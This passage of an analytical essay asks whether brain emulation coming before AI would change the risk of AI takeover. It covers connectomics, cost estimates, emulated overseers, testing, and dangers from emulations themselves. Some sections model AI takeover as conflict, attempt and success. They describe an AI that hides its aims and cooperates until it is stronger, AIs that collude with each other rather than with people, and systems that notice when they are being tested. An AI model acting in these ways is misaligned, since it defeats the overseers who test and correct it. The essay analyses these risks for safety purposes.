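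One commenter objected that a sensible project would begin with small animals, and that an emulated mouse would not become superintelligent however long it ran. The author replied that somebody else could enlarge the mouse's cortex many times over and train it, and that the danger would grow as the project moved on to monkeys and chimpanzees.

The same commenter noted that AI developers can already see every activation inside a language model and still don't understand how it works. A complete record of a brain might be just as hard to understand. This is a good reason to doubt that scans will quickly lead to a theory of intelligence, but developers may not need one. They could copy a circuit from the brain, train the rest of the system around it and keep whatever improved the results.

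### Would mapping the brain help safety instead?

Byrnes agrees that understanding the brain's learning algorithms too soon would be dangerous, but he thinks connectomics, the mapping of the brain's connections, would mostly reveal other aspects of how the brain works. In his theory, the cortex, thalamus, striatum and cerebellum run large algorithms that learn how to get rewards, in the machine-learning sense. The hypothalamus and brainstem help decide what counts as a reward. Their jobs include producing innate drives such as hunger and, he believes, the instincts behind human social behaviour.

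Mapping an adult's cortex is like printing out a trained language model's weights. The printout contains what the model has learned, but only indirect evidence of how the training worked. Researchers have also studied the cortex so heavily that Byrnes expects further maps to add little. But the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits that nobody has examined closely, and knowing how they connect would greatly help researchers work out what they do.

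Byrnes wants researchers to understand these circuits before they understand the cortex. If the order were reversed, people might have a learning algorithm powerful enough for AGI without knowing how to make it compassionate. Most neuroscientists interested in AI are working on the learning systems, which he also thinks are easier to understand because the cortex is fairly uniform.

A commenter on the net-harm post made a similar case and said the alternative is slow. This part of the brain has a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and researchers carefully characterise about ten a year. At that pace, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A connectome could show which groups to study first, though it wouldn't replace those studies.

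Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, also want maps of the deep-brain structures involved in reward, self-control and social behaviour. Developers train language models partly on people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Marblestone and Payne worry that this changes how a model behaves without changing its internal drives, and they hope that studying the brain's reward circuits will lead to a better training method.

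Nobody has yet shown that a reward circuit found in a brain makes an AI system safer, so the benefit is as speculative as the harm. The net-harm post gives a more basic reason to doubt the benefit. Research that avoids the question of how intelligence works is safer to publish, but it probably won't explain what happens to a mind's values as the mind changes itself. Another commenter, who hopes emulation might revive people with preserved brains, thought connectomics was unlikely to do much for either AI capabilities or safety.

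The two sides partly agree. The commenter who defended connectomics agreed with the post about projects that aim at a complete human emulation. Byrnes supports Eon Systems' efforts to map connections but expects it to struggle with the simulation. A funder could accept both arguments by paying for maps of the hypothalamus but not for models of how the cortex learns. The main remaining disagreement is over how much risk of earlier AGI is acceptable in return for progress on alignment.

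Timing is a problem for Byrnes's plan too. In 2023 he thought it reasonable to hope for whole primate connectomes in the 2020s and human ones in the 2030s. The US programme described earlier aims only to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse map in place by 2033. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s, a human map will come too late to influence its design, although researchers might finish mapping the hypothalamus before the rest of the brain.

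### How much would emulation funding speed up AI?

The 2026 memo contains the only numerical estimate among these arguments, in an appendix written mostly by Claude. The estimate is for a $100 million investment in emulation before AGI. It multiplies F₁, neuroscience's share of AI progress, by F₂, the investment as a share of one year's spending on the kinds of neuroscience relevant to AI.

Days by which AI arrives sooner = F₁ × F₂ × 365

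| Estimate | F₁ | F₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 5% | 0.2 days |
| Central | 3% | 7% | 0.8 days |
| High | 10% | 10% | 4 days |

The estimate of F₁ rests partly on a list of 20 major innovations in deep learning. Neuroscience was a direct cause of only two: the original idea of a neural network, and convolutional networks, long the standard design for recognising images. Another five had a weak connection to brain research, and 13 had none, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. AI research has sometimes influenced neuroscience instead. Richard Sutton developed temporal-difference learning from psychology and mathematics, and neuroscientists found signs of something similar in the brain's dopamine system nearly a decade later.

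Counting innovations is crude because it weights the neural network and dropout, a technique for making networks more reliable, equally. Every other item on the list is of little use without some kind of neural network, so this one idea from biology may have mattered more than most of the rest together. But it dates from the 1950s, and the memo finds almost no contribution from biology in the past five years. The past may also be a poor guide to emulation research, which would study the brain's learning rules much more directly than most neuroscience has.

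An average of less than a day could also reflect a small chance of a very large effect. The memo considers a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience supplies a missing insight and brings AGI forward by five years. That averages one year per decade, which gives an F₁ of 10%. With the central value for F₂, the $100 million would then hasten AI by about 2.6 days on average, which would mean roughly a 1-in-700 chance of AI arriving five years sooner and otherwise no effect.

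The memo and the net-harm post reach very different conclusions partly because they are about different amounts of research. The post is about a programme that makes serious progress towards a human emulation, which might cost tens of billions of dollars. If the memo's central estimate scaled in proportion to spending, $30 billion would hasten AI by about eight months. The effect probably isn't proportional, and AGI might well arrive before anyone had spent the money. Still, someone could reasonably regard a $100 million grant as nearly harmless and a complete emulation programme as dangerous.

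### Does coupling matter when other AI is ahead?

One commenter on the net-harm post thought it mostly didn't matter whether brain research leaked to AI companies, because they are already making rapid progress without it. In this commenter's view, the companies will build superintelligence anyway unless governments ban AI research, and under a ban they couldn't use the leaked results.

The post's author replied that the plan to use emulations against dangerous AI assumes a human brain can do something important that AI still can't. If that's true, researchers will get some of that ability working on a computer before they finish the emulation, and AI developers can take it. If AI can already do everything a brain can, the emulation has no special advantage.

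This reply leaves out the possibility that people might value an emulation because they trust it, even if AI could do the same work faster and more cheaply. In that case, partial emulations would give AI companies little they didn't already have, and the danger from coupling would be small.

How much coupling matters therefore depends on how de novo AI develops. If it reaches AGI in the next few years, brain research will have little time to affect the result. Coupling would matter much more if AI stalled because it lacked some ability that brains have, since neuroscience might then show how to build that ability. A stall is also one of the few situations in which emulation has a good chance of coming first, and coupling would reduce that chance.

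AI is also speeding up brain research. Jain and Lichtman (2026), two leaders in connectomics, expect AI to drive much of the field's progress, partly by enabling predictive models of neural circuits. Such models could be steps towards an emulation, but some would also be partial emulations of the kind that the net-harm post warns about.

A government ban on AGI raises a similar problem. The earlier calculation gave emulation a 50% chance of arriving by 2075 if AI development stopped while brain research continued, which put its overall chance of coming first at about 9%. Suppose that brain-like AI got there before emulation in half of those cases. Emulation's chance during the ban would fall to 25%, and its overall chance to

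0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 25% ≈ 6%.

To prevent this, the ban would also have to cover research on brain-like AI. The post's author hopes that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could slow such work considerably. The commenter who defended connectomics thinks this very unlikely, because researchers can develop new approaches with small experimental models and publish the results online. Many of them also believe that their alternatives to language models will make AI safer, so a campaign against language models could win them support.

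## If emulation came first, would later AI be less likely to usurp human control?

Emulation will probably not come first. If it did, more capable AI would probably still follow, and the emulations could help build it, monitor it and, if necessary, resist it. Salamon and others have argued that this would make a takeover by AI less likely. Whether they are right depends largely on how fast and numerous the emulations would be and what the people running them chose to do.

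For an AI to usurp control, somebody must first build a capable AI whose aims conflict with ours. The AI must then attempt to take control, and the attempt must succeed:

P(usurpation) = P(conflict) × P(attempt, given conflict) × P(success, given an attempt)

"AI" here excludes emulations, whose own bids for power are a separate danger. Suppose that without emulations the three probabilities were 40%, 50% and 50%, which gives a 10% chance of usurpation. If emulations halved all three, the chance of usurpation would fall to 1.25%. But if emulations halved the chance of success while a rush to build AI doubled the chance of conflict, the chance of usurpation would still be 10%.

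### Turning a lead into research time

Salamon and Shulman's main argument is about preventing the conflict of aims. Projects racing to build AI have a reason to skimp on safety, because the careful ones may lose. A project with a long lead can afford to take care, and emulation could make the same lead worth much more. Salamon took the atomic bomb as her example, which the United States had four years before any other country. If the leader in a race for emulation had the same advantage, and its emulated researchers ran at 1,000 times human speed, they would have

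4 years × 1,000 = 4,000 years

to design safety measures before a rival caught up. At five times human speed, roughly the limit of the machine described in the 2026 memo, they would have 20 years. That is still a long time in AI research, since the transformer dates only from 2017, but it is a career rather than the length of recorded history.

The number of researchers matters as well as their speed. By the memo's estimates, 1% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 20 emulations. Over a four-year lead, each would do 20 years of work, for a total of 400 researcher-years, as much as 100 ordinary researchers would do in that time. At $40,000 an hour each, the emulations would cost about $28 billion to run. The 100 people, at $200 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, would cost $160 million.

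The extra money would pay for one mind that can quickly do long work in which each step depends on the last. A hundred people can work on a hundred problems at once, but they can't easily finish 20 years of one person's sequential work in four. Fast emulations could do something that no amount of hiring could if making AI safe requires that kind of work, but they would mostly be a more expensive substitute for staff if the work can easily be divided among many people.

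But these costs are for 2026 chips. If emulation comes first, it will probably be because AI has taken decades longer than most people expect, and computing should be cheaper by then. If the price fell a hundredfold, an emulation would cost $400 an hour to run, or $80 for each hour of its own experience at five times human speed, which is less than half the cost of the professional. Cheaper chips would help less with speed, because speed also depends on how quickly messages travel between chips.

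Faster thinking also helps some kinds of research more than others. A month-long training run would feel like five months to a researcher at five times human speed, and like 83 years at 1,000 times. Very fast emulations would therefore have to spend most of their time on theory or on small, quick experiments, whereas much of today's safety research consists of training and testing large models.

Salamon saw an advantage in emulations speeding up along with their hardware. She repeated Eliezer Yudkowsky's joke about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", by which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Part of the danger is that computers get faster while the people using them do not. Computers would not seem to be getting faster to emulations, who would find it easier to keep track of the AI programs they were studying.

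None of this works with frozen emulations, because a researcher who forgot each day's results could not do 20 years of research in 20 years of running time.

### Emulations would speed up AI too

The most obvious objection, which Salamon raised herself, is that emulated researchers could also build the dangerous AI faster.

Suppose that, at the present pace, researchers need 30 years to learn how to make AGI safe but only 20 to build it. If emulations do both jobs five times faster, the safety research would take six years and building AGI would take four. AGI would still arrive before anybody knows how to make it safe, because speeding up both jobs equally doesn't change which one finishes first.

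Emulations would change whether safety work or AGI is finished first only if they sped up safety work more than AI development. If they worked only on safety, that work would take six years, while ordinary researchers would still need 20 to build AGI. The lead-time argument therefore depends on the leading project choosing to use its lead for safety, even though the same staff could build a profitable AI. A lead makes that choice feasible but doesn't guarantee that the project will make it.

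Fast-thinking emulations may help safety research slightly more than AGI development if building AGI depends mainly on enormous training runs while safety depends more on theory. This advantage disappears if safety researchers also have to train large models to test their ideas.

Emulations might also reduce demand for AI, since they could do much of the work that companies want AI to do. If investors then saw less profit in AI, its development might slow. But spending on AI could easily rise instead. If emulations quadrupled the size of the economy and AI's share of spending fell by half, total spending on AI would still double. Emulated people would also need rest and might have rights, so employers would still have reasons to want AI.

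Hanson doubts that emulations would speed up AI as dramatically as some people fear. In one scenario, a million of the best researchers, each running a million times faster than a human, do three centuries of AI research in a tenth of a second. Hanson replies that each of them would cost at least a million times as much as an emulation running at human speed, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford the team. Also, most innovation happens outside formal research, and in some fields where economists have measured progress, it has grown with roughly the square root of the number of researchers. At that rate, 100 times as many researchers would produce only ten times as much progress.

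This makes a sudden leap in AI less worrying, but it weakens the hope for safety by the same amount. If returns diminish that steeply, 4,000 years of emulated work would yield far less than 4,000 years of progress at today's rate.

### Keeping the lead

Salamon and Shulman assume in their arithmetic that the leader's rivals have no emulations until the four years are up. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom expected emulation to extend the lead of whoever developed it, perhaps enough for that group to go on to develop AI with little interference from others.

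But an emulation is software, so a rival could steal a working copy. If that happened after six months, the leader would have had 500 years of uncontested research at 1,000 times human speed, but only two and a half years at five times. Both sides would then have fast researchers, and the pressure to cut corners would return.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) think that making emulation technology open would make it safer if people can keep the computers that run emulations secure, but may make it more dangerous if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure. They tentatively favour open research and free software.

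Eckersley and Sandberg's advice to share the technology is hard to combine with the lead-time argument, because a project that publishes its methods gives away much of its lead. A project could keep its lead if computers can be made secure, but that would go against their advice. If computers can't be made secure, theft may end the lead early. A government that wanted both openness and time for safety research would have to slow AI development by other means, such as an agreement among the leading projects.

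### Deterring an attempt, and stopping one

An AI whose aims conflict with ours might still decide not to try to take over. Suppose it values complete control at 1, failure at 0, and its existing position at some value v in between. If p is the chance that an attempt would succeed, an attempt is worthwhile when

p > v

Better defences lower p, so they can deter attempts as well as defeat them. If the AI values its position at 0.3, defences that cut its chance of success from 40% to 20% would make an attempt no longer worth the risk. Deterrence works only if the AI judges its chances correctly and can't improve them by waiting. An AI that expected to be much stronger next year might cooperate until then, and the developers might mistake its patience for good motives.

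Bostrom gave two reasons why emulations would make AI easier to control. AI should arrive less explosively in a world that already contains many fast digital minds, because it would have a smaller advantage over them. An AI is also probably easier to control when the mental gap between it and its controllers is smaller.

Hanson's 2011 blog post *Hurry Or Delay Ems?* makes a similar argument. People who hope to prove that an AI is safe before switching it on have a reason to delay emulation, along with other AI technology, until they can. But if such proofs are impossible, people will have to control AI as it runs. The controllers should then be as numerous and as fast as possible compared with the AI, and emulations could be much more numerous and much faster than biological people.

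How much the extra speed matters depends on whether people could share the work instead. Imagine an AI that proposes one action a second, each of which takes a person a minute to review. Sixty people could keep up with it. So could 12 emulations running at five times human speed, but at 2026 prices they would cost $480,000 an hour, compared with $12,000 for the people. However many people there were, each decision would still take a minute, while an emulation would take 12 seconds. Emulations would be most useful where a minute's delay is dangerous, such as when stopping an intrusion into a computer network. Even five times human speed might not be enough, since language models already write far faster than that.

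A society with emulations might also be better prepared for AI. Its police would have dealt with digital criminals who could think quickly, copy themselves and hide on other people's machines. Emulated people would have a personal reason to want every large computer inspected, because a kidnapper could hold a stolen copy of them on a private server. Such inspections would leave an AI fewer places to run unnoticed.

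The same society might give an AI more to seize. Emulations need huge amounts of computing hardware, and an AI that captured it could run many copies of itself. The defenders would run on that hardware too, so an intruder might be able to switch them off or rewrite them through a network connection, which it can't do to human guards. The defenders might also all be in a few places. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* notes that fast uploads might solve other dangers before they got out of hand, but that a few large bombs could kill them all if they lived in a handful of giant cities, as Hanson suggests they might.

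An AI could have every advantage of an emulation, including speed and ease of copying, and its developers could give it more by redesigning it for the work. Emulations would narrow the gap between people and AI, but would not close it for long unless somebody could improve them too.

### Could anyone trust the copies?

The argument so far assumes that emulated researchers and guards would be on humanity's side, which the 2026 memo questions. Developers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and by the time emulations existed, developers would have put far more effort into designing, training and testing AI systems than emulations. People are not obviously trustworthy, and even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy after waking up as software, in circumstances no human has ever faced.

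An imperfect copy would be worse. Drugs and small genetic differences can noticeably change how people think, so the author thinks an attempt to upload someone could quite possibly produce a person who was "effectively drunk or insane". Making a copy more intelligent would be a much bigger change than a drug causes, and the effects would probably be harder to interpret than those of changing an AI whose design the developers control.

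Supporters of emulation reply that the memo uses the wrong standard. Digital people might be less predictable than biological ones, especially after enhancement, but they would start with nearly all of the values that people share, which an AI might not do by default. On this view, people could trust emulations about as much as they trust each other, and wouldn't need them to be morally perfect.

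In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the dialogue on Dalrymple's plan, Sandberg added that people know roughly how human minds work and can recognise when something is seriously wrong with one. A failing emulation would usually fail in familiar human ways. He distinguished this from a "humanish" system, which looks and behaves much like a person but works differently inside. He expected that researchers could tell the two apart by checking whether the copy's responses had the same causes as in a living brain. He also thought the simplest way to fake many human traits would be to have them. But if the builders had used machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge, the copy might be humanish in exactly the parts that nobody could compare with a living brain.

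Bostrom worried that preserving someone's values might require a more accurate copy than preserving the skills that make the copy useful. A company could then have an emulated engineer with the original's skills before it had one with the original's values, and it would have little commercial reason to keep improving the copy. He also doubted that human nature was a good model, since people are often not very nice. John (2016), in *Whole Brain Emulation as a Building Block for AGI*, asks whose brain the engineers would use, given that everybody's reasoning has flaws.

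Salamon's answer was to rely on careful organisation as well as on good people. An employer could test an emulation, restart it from a saved state and test it again in a different situation, then give it a narrow role inside a larger system. The system might be more predictable than any of its members. She called this arrangement dystopian and compared it to the Panopticon, a prison designed so that a guard could observe any inmate at any time. She recognised that moral objections might prevent anyone from building such a system.

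Repeated tests would provide real but limited evidence that an emulation is trustworthy. If it passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than one in 1,000 similar ones. A copy that failed one in 1,000 would still betray its employer about ten times in 10,000 decisions. The tests also provide little evidence about how a copy would behave in different situations, or when it realises it is being tested. Using a thousand copies of one person wouldn't provide a thousand independent safeguards, because an argument or a bribe that corrupts one may corrupt them all. Copying several different people would reduce that risk. Developers can run the same tests on a language model for a tiny fraction of the cost.

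Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about which technology arrives first. The memo predicts that AGI will arrive before emulation, so emulations would compete with AI systems that were thoroughly tested and more capable. If emulation came first, there would be no AGI to compete with. Emulated researchers would instead be compared with the humans who would otherwise do the job, and a faithful copy might well be as trustworthy. The memo's objection would still partly apply, because language models that fell short of AGI could do some of the research and monitoring, and people would have decades of experience with them.

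Developers can see inside a language model, but they could also read every number in an emulation. AI's advantage here comes mainly from years of research on interpreting and testing language models, and nobody could begin that kind of research on a human emulation until one existed.

The invented figures below illustrate how much the answer depends on what kind of emulations arrive and what their owners do with them.

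| Scenario | Conflict | Attempt | Success | Usurpation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No emulations | 40% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Many fast, trusted emulations and one careful leader | 20% | 40% | 25% | 2% |
| A few dozen costly emulations at five times human speed | 38% | 50% | 48% | 9% |
| Many fast emulations and several projects racing | 55% | 50% | 40% | 11% |

With the hardware of 2026, the result would be close to the row with a few dozen emulations, and it would hardly matter whether emulation or AI came first. Several decades from now, emulations might be cheap and plentiful, and then the behaviour of the leading projects would matter more than the technology. In the racing scenario, better defences make a takeover harder, but the projects build AI so carelessly that the overall risk is slightly higher than with no emulations.

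### Hanson's case that the order matters less

Hanson thinks emulations will probably come first, but he doesn't rely on them to save humanity from AI. He expects AI to improve gradually whichever comes first, so he thinks people can deal with problems as they arise. In the 2011 post he gave little weight to the idea that emulations could control AI, because he thought it "pretty unlikely" that a single machine would suddenly take over the world.

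His argument depends on how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large jumps. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he used the example of a technology expected in about 200 years. If it could arrive only in one great leap, it would have roughly a one in 200 chance of arriving next year, which might be enough to justify preparing now. If it required many small steps, it would take 200 years, give or take perhaps 10%, and everyone would see it coming.

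He thinks the evidence suggests that progress comes mostly in small steps. The most-cited papers in any academic field receive only a modest share of all its citations. The performance of the best locomotives has risen fairly smoothly since about 1800, and the biggest jumps account for little of the total gain. Big ideas usually need many small ones before they work. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was a jump, but one in line with the previous 70 years of computing.

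He therefore thinks most safety work should wait. He compared early work on AI risk to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. They would not have known enough about the problem to do anything useful, and later generations would have more resources to spend on it.

Hanson also rejects an argument that doesn't require a sudden leap. He understood Paul Christiano to be worried that people would delegate more and more to AI systems that served them badly, and that this would get worse as the systems became smarter. Hanson replied that economists have long studied the problem of controlling agents and have not found that it gets worse when the agents are smarter. Christiano answered that he hadn't been making that argument. The economists' findings may not extend to AI anyway, because they come from studying humans, whose abilities vary within a narrow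 range and who live under the same laws as their employers.

Even if progress is gradual for emulations, it may not be for people. Hanson has estimated that AI built by conventional means might take about three centuries at past rates of progress, or 20 doublings of the world economy at 15 years each. If emulations appeared halfway through, ten doublings would remain. He expects an emulation economy to double every month or so, and emulations to run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into each doubling. Biological people would then have about ten months to prepare for advanced AI, while emulations would have at least 1,000 years of their own time.

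A reply to Hanson at Econlib (2016), an economics website, uses this difference in speed against him. A small risk of conflict between emulations and humans in each generation of emulations becomes a very large risk in each human generation, because so many emulated generations fit inside it. The same reasoning applies to AI. A thousand years contains 40 generations of 25 years. If each had a 1% chance of losing control of an AI, the chance over the whole period would be

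1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%,

all within ten months of ordinary time. At five times human speed, only five emulated generations would fit into a human one, and the chance per human generation would be about 5%. Slow emulations would give people less help, but they would also leave them more time to react.

The Econlib piece also argues that political, economic and technological bottlenecks will keep the economy from ever doubling in a year, let alone a month. If so, Hanson's ten remaining doublings would take more than ten years instead of ten months, so his gradual transition would be more gradual for people as well.

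Hanson is right that the order matters little to the risk of usurpation only if AI improves in small steps and those steps spread quickly enough that no system gets far ahead of the rest. The second condition has held up fairly well so far, but the first is more doubtful. Hanson said in 2019 that examples of large individual innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view of intelligence. The transformer is a candidate, because the same basic design improved results in translation, programming and many other tasks. He could answer that these gains required years of smaller improvements and a vast amount of computing.

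He would also need the warning signs to appear while people could still act on them. Gradual progress makes this more likely, because a weak AI with bad aims may make a clumsy attempt to take control that people can defeat and learn from. But if AI systems learn to hide their aims before they become dangerous, their abilities could grow steadily for years while their motives looked better than they were. Having several systems of similar strength would not help much if they found it easier to cooperate with each other than with people. In these cases, fast and trustworthy overseers would be valuable even without a sudden leap in AI ability, so it would matter a good deal whether emulations already existed to fill that role.

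## What dangers would emulations themselves bring?

Emulations able to police an AI could also seize power, for themselves or for whoever owned the computers they ran on. Competition could change what they wanted, and thieves could copy them and put the copies to work. Emulations might also suffer badly, even if no humans were harmed.

### How one person's copies could take power

Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members accept deletion for the sake of the group. He called these groups superorganisms, a term biologists use for insect colonies.

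Some people may already have an outlook that would let their emulations accept deletion. Someone who thinks a near-identical copy's survival is as good as her own might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. In a survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. This result suggests that many people have a broad idea of survival, although the question wasn't about copies who exist side by side. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death for her country.

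Shulman's argument starts from the observation that people work much better when rested and alert. An employer could therefore save an emulation's state at its best moment, start a fresh copy from it for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. He thought this could increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that short-lived copies would cut costs by a factor of two or three, although the employer would lose whatever each copy had learned. Unlike most people, members of a superorganism would not try to escape deletion.

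A superorganism could also improve itself by experiment. It could teach a million copies of one member using different methods, use the best student as the template for the next round, and delete the rest. Some of the methods would work only for that one mind, so rivals could not simply copy them.

Competition would then turn a small advantage into dominance, because owners will keep adding copies as long as an emulation earns more than its hardware costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hardware for one emulation rents for $10 an hour, and that an independent emulation does $10 worth of work in that time while a member of a superorganism does $12 worth. The superorganism can keep copying itself until it has bid the rent up to nearly $12, at which point independent emulations can't afford to run.

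A government could ban superorganisms, but Shulman expected countries to compete too. He thought an emulation economy might double every few weeks. If two countries started with equal economies, and one doubled every three weeks and the other every four, the first would be 20 times as large as the second after a year. With doubling times of 15 and 20 years, the gap after a year would be only about 1%. Governments that banned superorganisms might have to drop the ban or submit to a country that allowed them.

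Superorganisms might also be more willing to go to war. In Shulman's example, a surprise attack would destroy the enemy completely, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacking side. Ordinary people on that side would each face a 90% chance of death, but a superorganism could restore its lost members from saved copies, using hardware built with captured resources.

The winners could staff an army, a civil service and a police force with copies of a single tested mind, and replace each copy before its loyalties shifted. They could also assign a copy to watch each of the other residents. Shulman noted that such a force could enforce a permanent totalitarian state, but could just as easily uphold a liberal constitution or inspect rival countries for banned weapons. A superorganism would have usurped control if it used such a force to seize lasting power, but not if it merely grew rich.

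The weakest assumption is probably that a very large group can keep its values the same without giving up much. Hanson challenged it in his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*. Successful species and organisations often achieve strong loyalty within a family or a firm, but much less across a nation. Copies adapt to their different jobs, and what they have learned may be hard to merge into one mind. If the group instead keeps resetting every copy to a single original, that original may be much worse at each job than a specialist.

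Hanson also thinks contracts could provide most of the same gains. Before copying itself, an emulation could agree that each copy will start with a set amount of money and end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Courts would have to enforce these agreements, but emulations would need property rights anyway, to protect them from copies of other people. He thinks Shulman shows at most that organisations would be somewhat larger than they are now.

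Hanson's reply is more convincing about the economy than about a coup, because an army doesn't have to outperform specialists at thousands of jobs. His own forecast in *The Age of Em* also involves much concentration. Most wages go to copies of about 1,000 people, and strong central rulers are more feasible than today, partly because they can think faster than their subjects and put their own copies in trusted posts.

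Hardware is currently the firmer limit. If each emulation needs 20,000 to 40,000 chips, the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2026 could run only 1,000 to 2,000 emulations, too few to police a country. Cheaper computing would gradually remove that limit.

### How emulations' values could change

Competition for work could change which values are common among emulations, even if no individual's values changed. Hanson's 1994 essay gives the example of an emulated contract lawyer who is willing to copy herself whenever the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. If the pay is good, she can borrow money to buy the copy's hardware and let the copy repay the loan. She, or another lawyer like her, will keep making copies until wages fall to the lowest level that any such lawyer accepts, and by then a large share of all contract lawyers may be copies of one person.

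Hanson explained in an interview with Gizmodo where wages would settle if factories could build the hardware quickly:

cost of an emulated worker = hardware + (cost of training ÷ number of trained copies)

If training a lawyer cost $1 million and her employer made 10,000 copies of her, each copy would have to earn back only $100 of that, so wages would be close to the cost of the hardware. *The Age of Em* predicts that once emulations of about 1,000 people are competing for jobs, and engineers have found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages will be within a factor of four of the hardware cost.

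Such a market selects for certain kinds of people. If 999 out of 1,000 scanned people insist on free evenings and one is happy to work 12 hours a day for her running costs, employers will mostly copy her. A few years later, nearly all emulations may be workaholics, even though no individual's attitude to work has changed. Hanson argued in 1994 that natural selection on human values is slow because a generation takes decades, and the world changes faster than that. An emulation needs no childhood, so the population could grow as fast as factories could build computers.

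The economist Bryan Caplan, in his Econlib reply to Hanson, thinks employers would go much further and copy the most "robot-like" people, who have little personal life and serve without complaint. He concludes that emulations would be too docile to threaten humanity. But docile emulations would also obey an owner who wanted to overthrow the government, so selecting for docility could make a coup by owners more likely even as it made a revolt by emulations less likely.

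Trying to become more intelligent could also change emulations' values. Nobody knows how to redesign a brain, but evolutionary search doesn't require that knowledge. An emulation would copy itself many times, alter each copy's brain slightly, test the copies, and repeat the process with the best performers. Most alterations would do damage, so the search would produce many impaired or mentally ill copies.

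The tests would measure intelligence, and nothing in the process would protect the original's values. An alteration that improved memory might also weaken pity, and the testers might not notice. To use an invented figure, if each round had a 2% chance of destroying some value that the original person considered essential, the chance after 50 rounds would be

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

A slower search would be safer. The improved copies could spend the time between rounds working out how to preserve their values, or stop once they were moderately smarter than people and try to design a safe AI instead. But this would work only if everyone with the technology showed the same restraint. Shulman feared that competition would force groups to adopt any change that raised productivity, even if it increased the risk of insanity or altered values.

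The people who ran the search might also be unusually reckless. The first scans will destroy the brain, which will deter cautious volunteers, and anyone horrified by the thought of creating broken copies of herself would refuse.

Evolutionary search may not get very far. *The Age of Em* assumes that brains are so complex and poorly understood that engineers can make only a limited set of useful adjustments. Testing would also take time. If judging whether a copy had become wiser took a year of its experience, 50 rounds at five times human speed would take ten calendar years, giving other people a good chance to notice and intervene.

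If the search succeeded, the resulting mind might keep some of the original's values. The outcome could then be much worse than people hoped but still much better than extinction. It could also be worse than extinction, because human brains have a capacity for cruelty that an AI might lack.

### War and stolen minds

Eckersley and Sandberg concluded that the danger of emulation probably depends on the order of the research leading up to it. They think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. If computers are still expensive when the first emulation appears, its copies will multiply only as fast as factories supply chips, but with cheap computers already widespread, one emulation could become millions within days, before governments have agreed on any rules.

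This is awkward for anyone who hopes emulation will come first. In most futures where it does, AI takes many decades to arrive, and hardware will probably be abundant by then.

Eckersley and Sandberg also thought, with less confidence, that it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start. A large and varied population might be safer because a single person's copies would find it harder to dominate. But if Byrnes is right that copying a brain without understanding it will probably fail, engineers may not have that option.

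Much depends on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation is comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights over processor time, but more likely to destabilise international politics if processor time is easy to steal.

An emulation cannot live or work without processor time. A hacker who takes over a data centre today gains some computing power, but in a world of emulations the hacker could also replace the emulations already running there with copies of loyal soldiers or engineers. A government that couldn't defend its computers might lose its population and its army in an afternoon. It would therefore have a strong reason to attack first, especially if its rival's economy was doubling every few weeks.

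Hanson also thinks poverty would make emulations more warlike, while their greater age would make them less so. Because they would live in a few huge cities, he expects fewer small wars but more big ones.

Thieves could steal emulations as well as processor time. Hanson warned in 1994 that pirates who stole one emulation could make millions of copies and torture them into working. To avoid this, an emulation might prefer to live in a physical body with a skull that would destroy its contents if anyone broke in, and might be afraid to travel as data over a network. Shulman expected the incentive to pirate emulations to be stronger than the incentive to pirate software today, because emulated labour would make up a much larger share of business costs than any program does.

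*The Age of Em* is less pessimistic about slavery, because free emulations would work for little more than their running costs, so enslaving them would save very little. This argument applies mainly to routine work. A thief might still want a copy of a general for the secrets she knows, or of an expert whose training cost millions.

Eckersley and Sandberg's tentative support for open research follows from their view of security. If many groups have the technology and can protect their computers, none of them can easily get far ahead, and outsiders can check the shared software for hidden tampering. If computers are insecure, openness also gives thieves the tools to run the minds they steal. The danger of evolutionary search is a reason to restrict the technology even when computers are secure, because a single careless group could start such a search. People should therefore prefer a regulated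 monopoly to wide access if they fear an accident of this kind more than they fear the monopoly.

### Harm to the emulations

*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) uses a fictional emulation called Emma to show what emulations might go through. A company creates her in the 2080s by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first her thoughts are incoherent, and she spends a very long time in states like dreaming or psychosis while engineers adjust her.

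Once she can think clearly, the company repeatedly tricks her into believing that she has escaped, to see whether she would harm people. If she chooses badly, it erases her memory, alters her brain and tests her again. It makes her feel fear or stress whenever she has unwelcome thoughts, until she stops having them. For office work, it keeps resetting her to a state where she believes she has just had a nap and a nice vacation.

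Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in this story. The company creates Emma for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, watches her constantly, exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and gives her no political voice. They think each could easily happen while a company was trying to make an emulation safe, though they don't predict that a typical emulation would suffer all ten.

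If emulations can suffer, the safeguards against a takeover by them may mean treating them worse. Shulman describes emulated police made trustworthy by exhaustive psychological testing, staged situations and regular deletion. Salamon's plan for reliable emulated workers also depended on restarting and retesting them.

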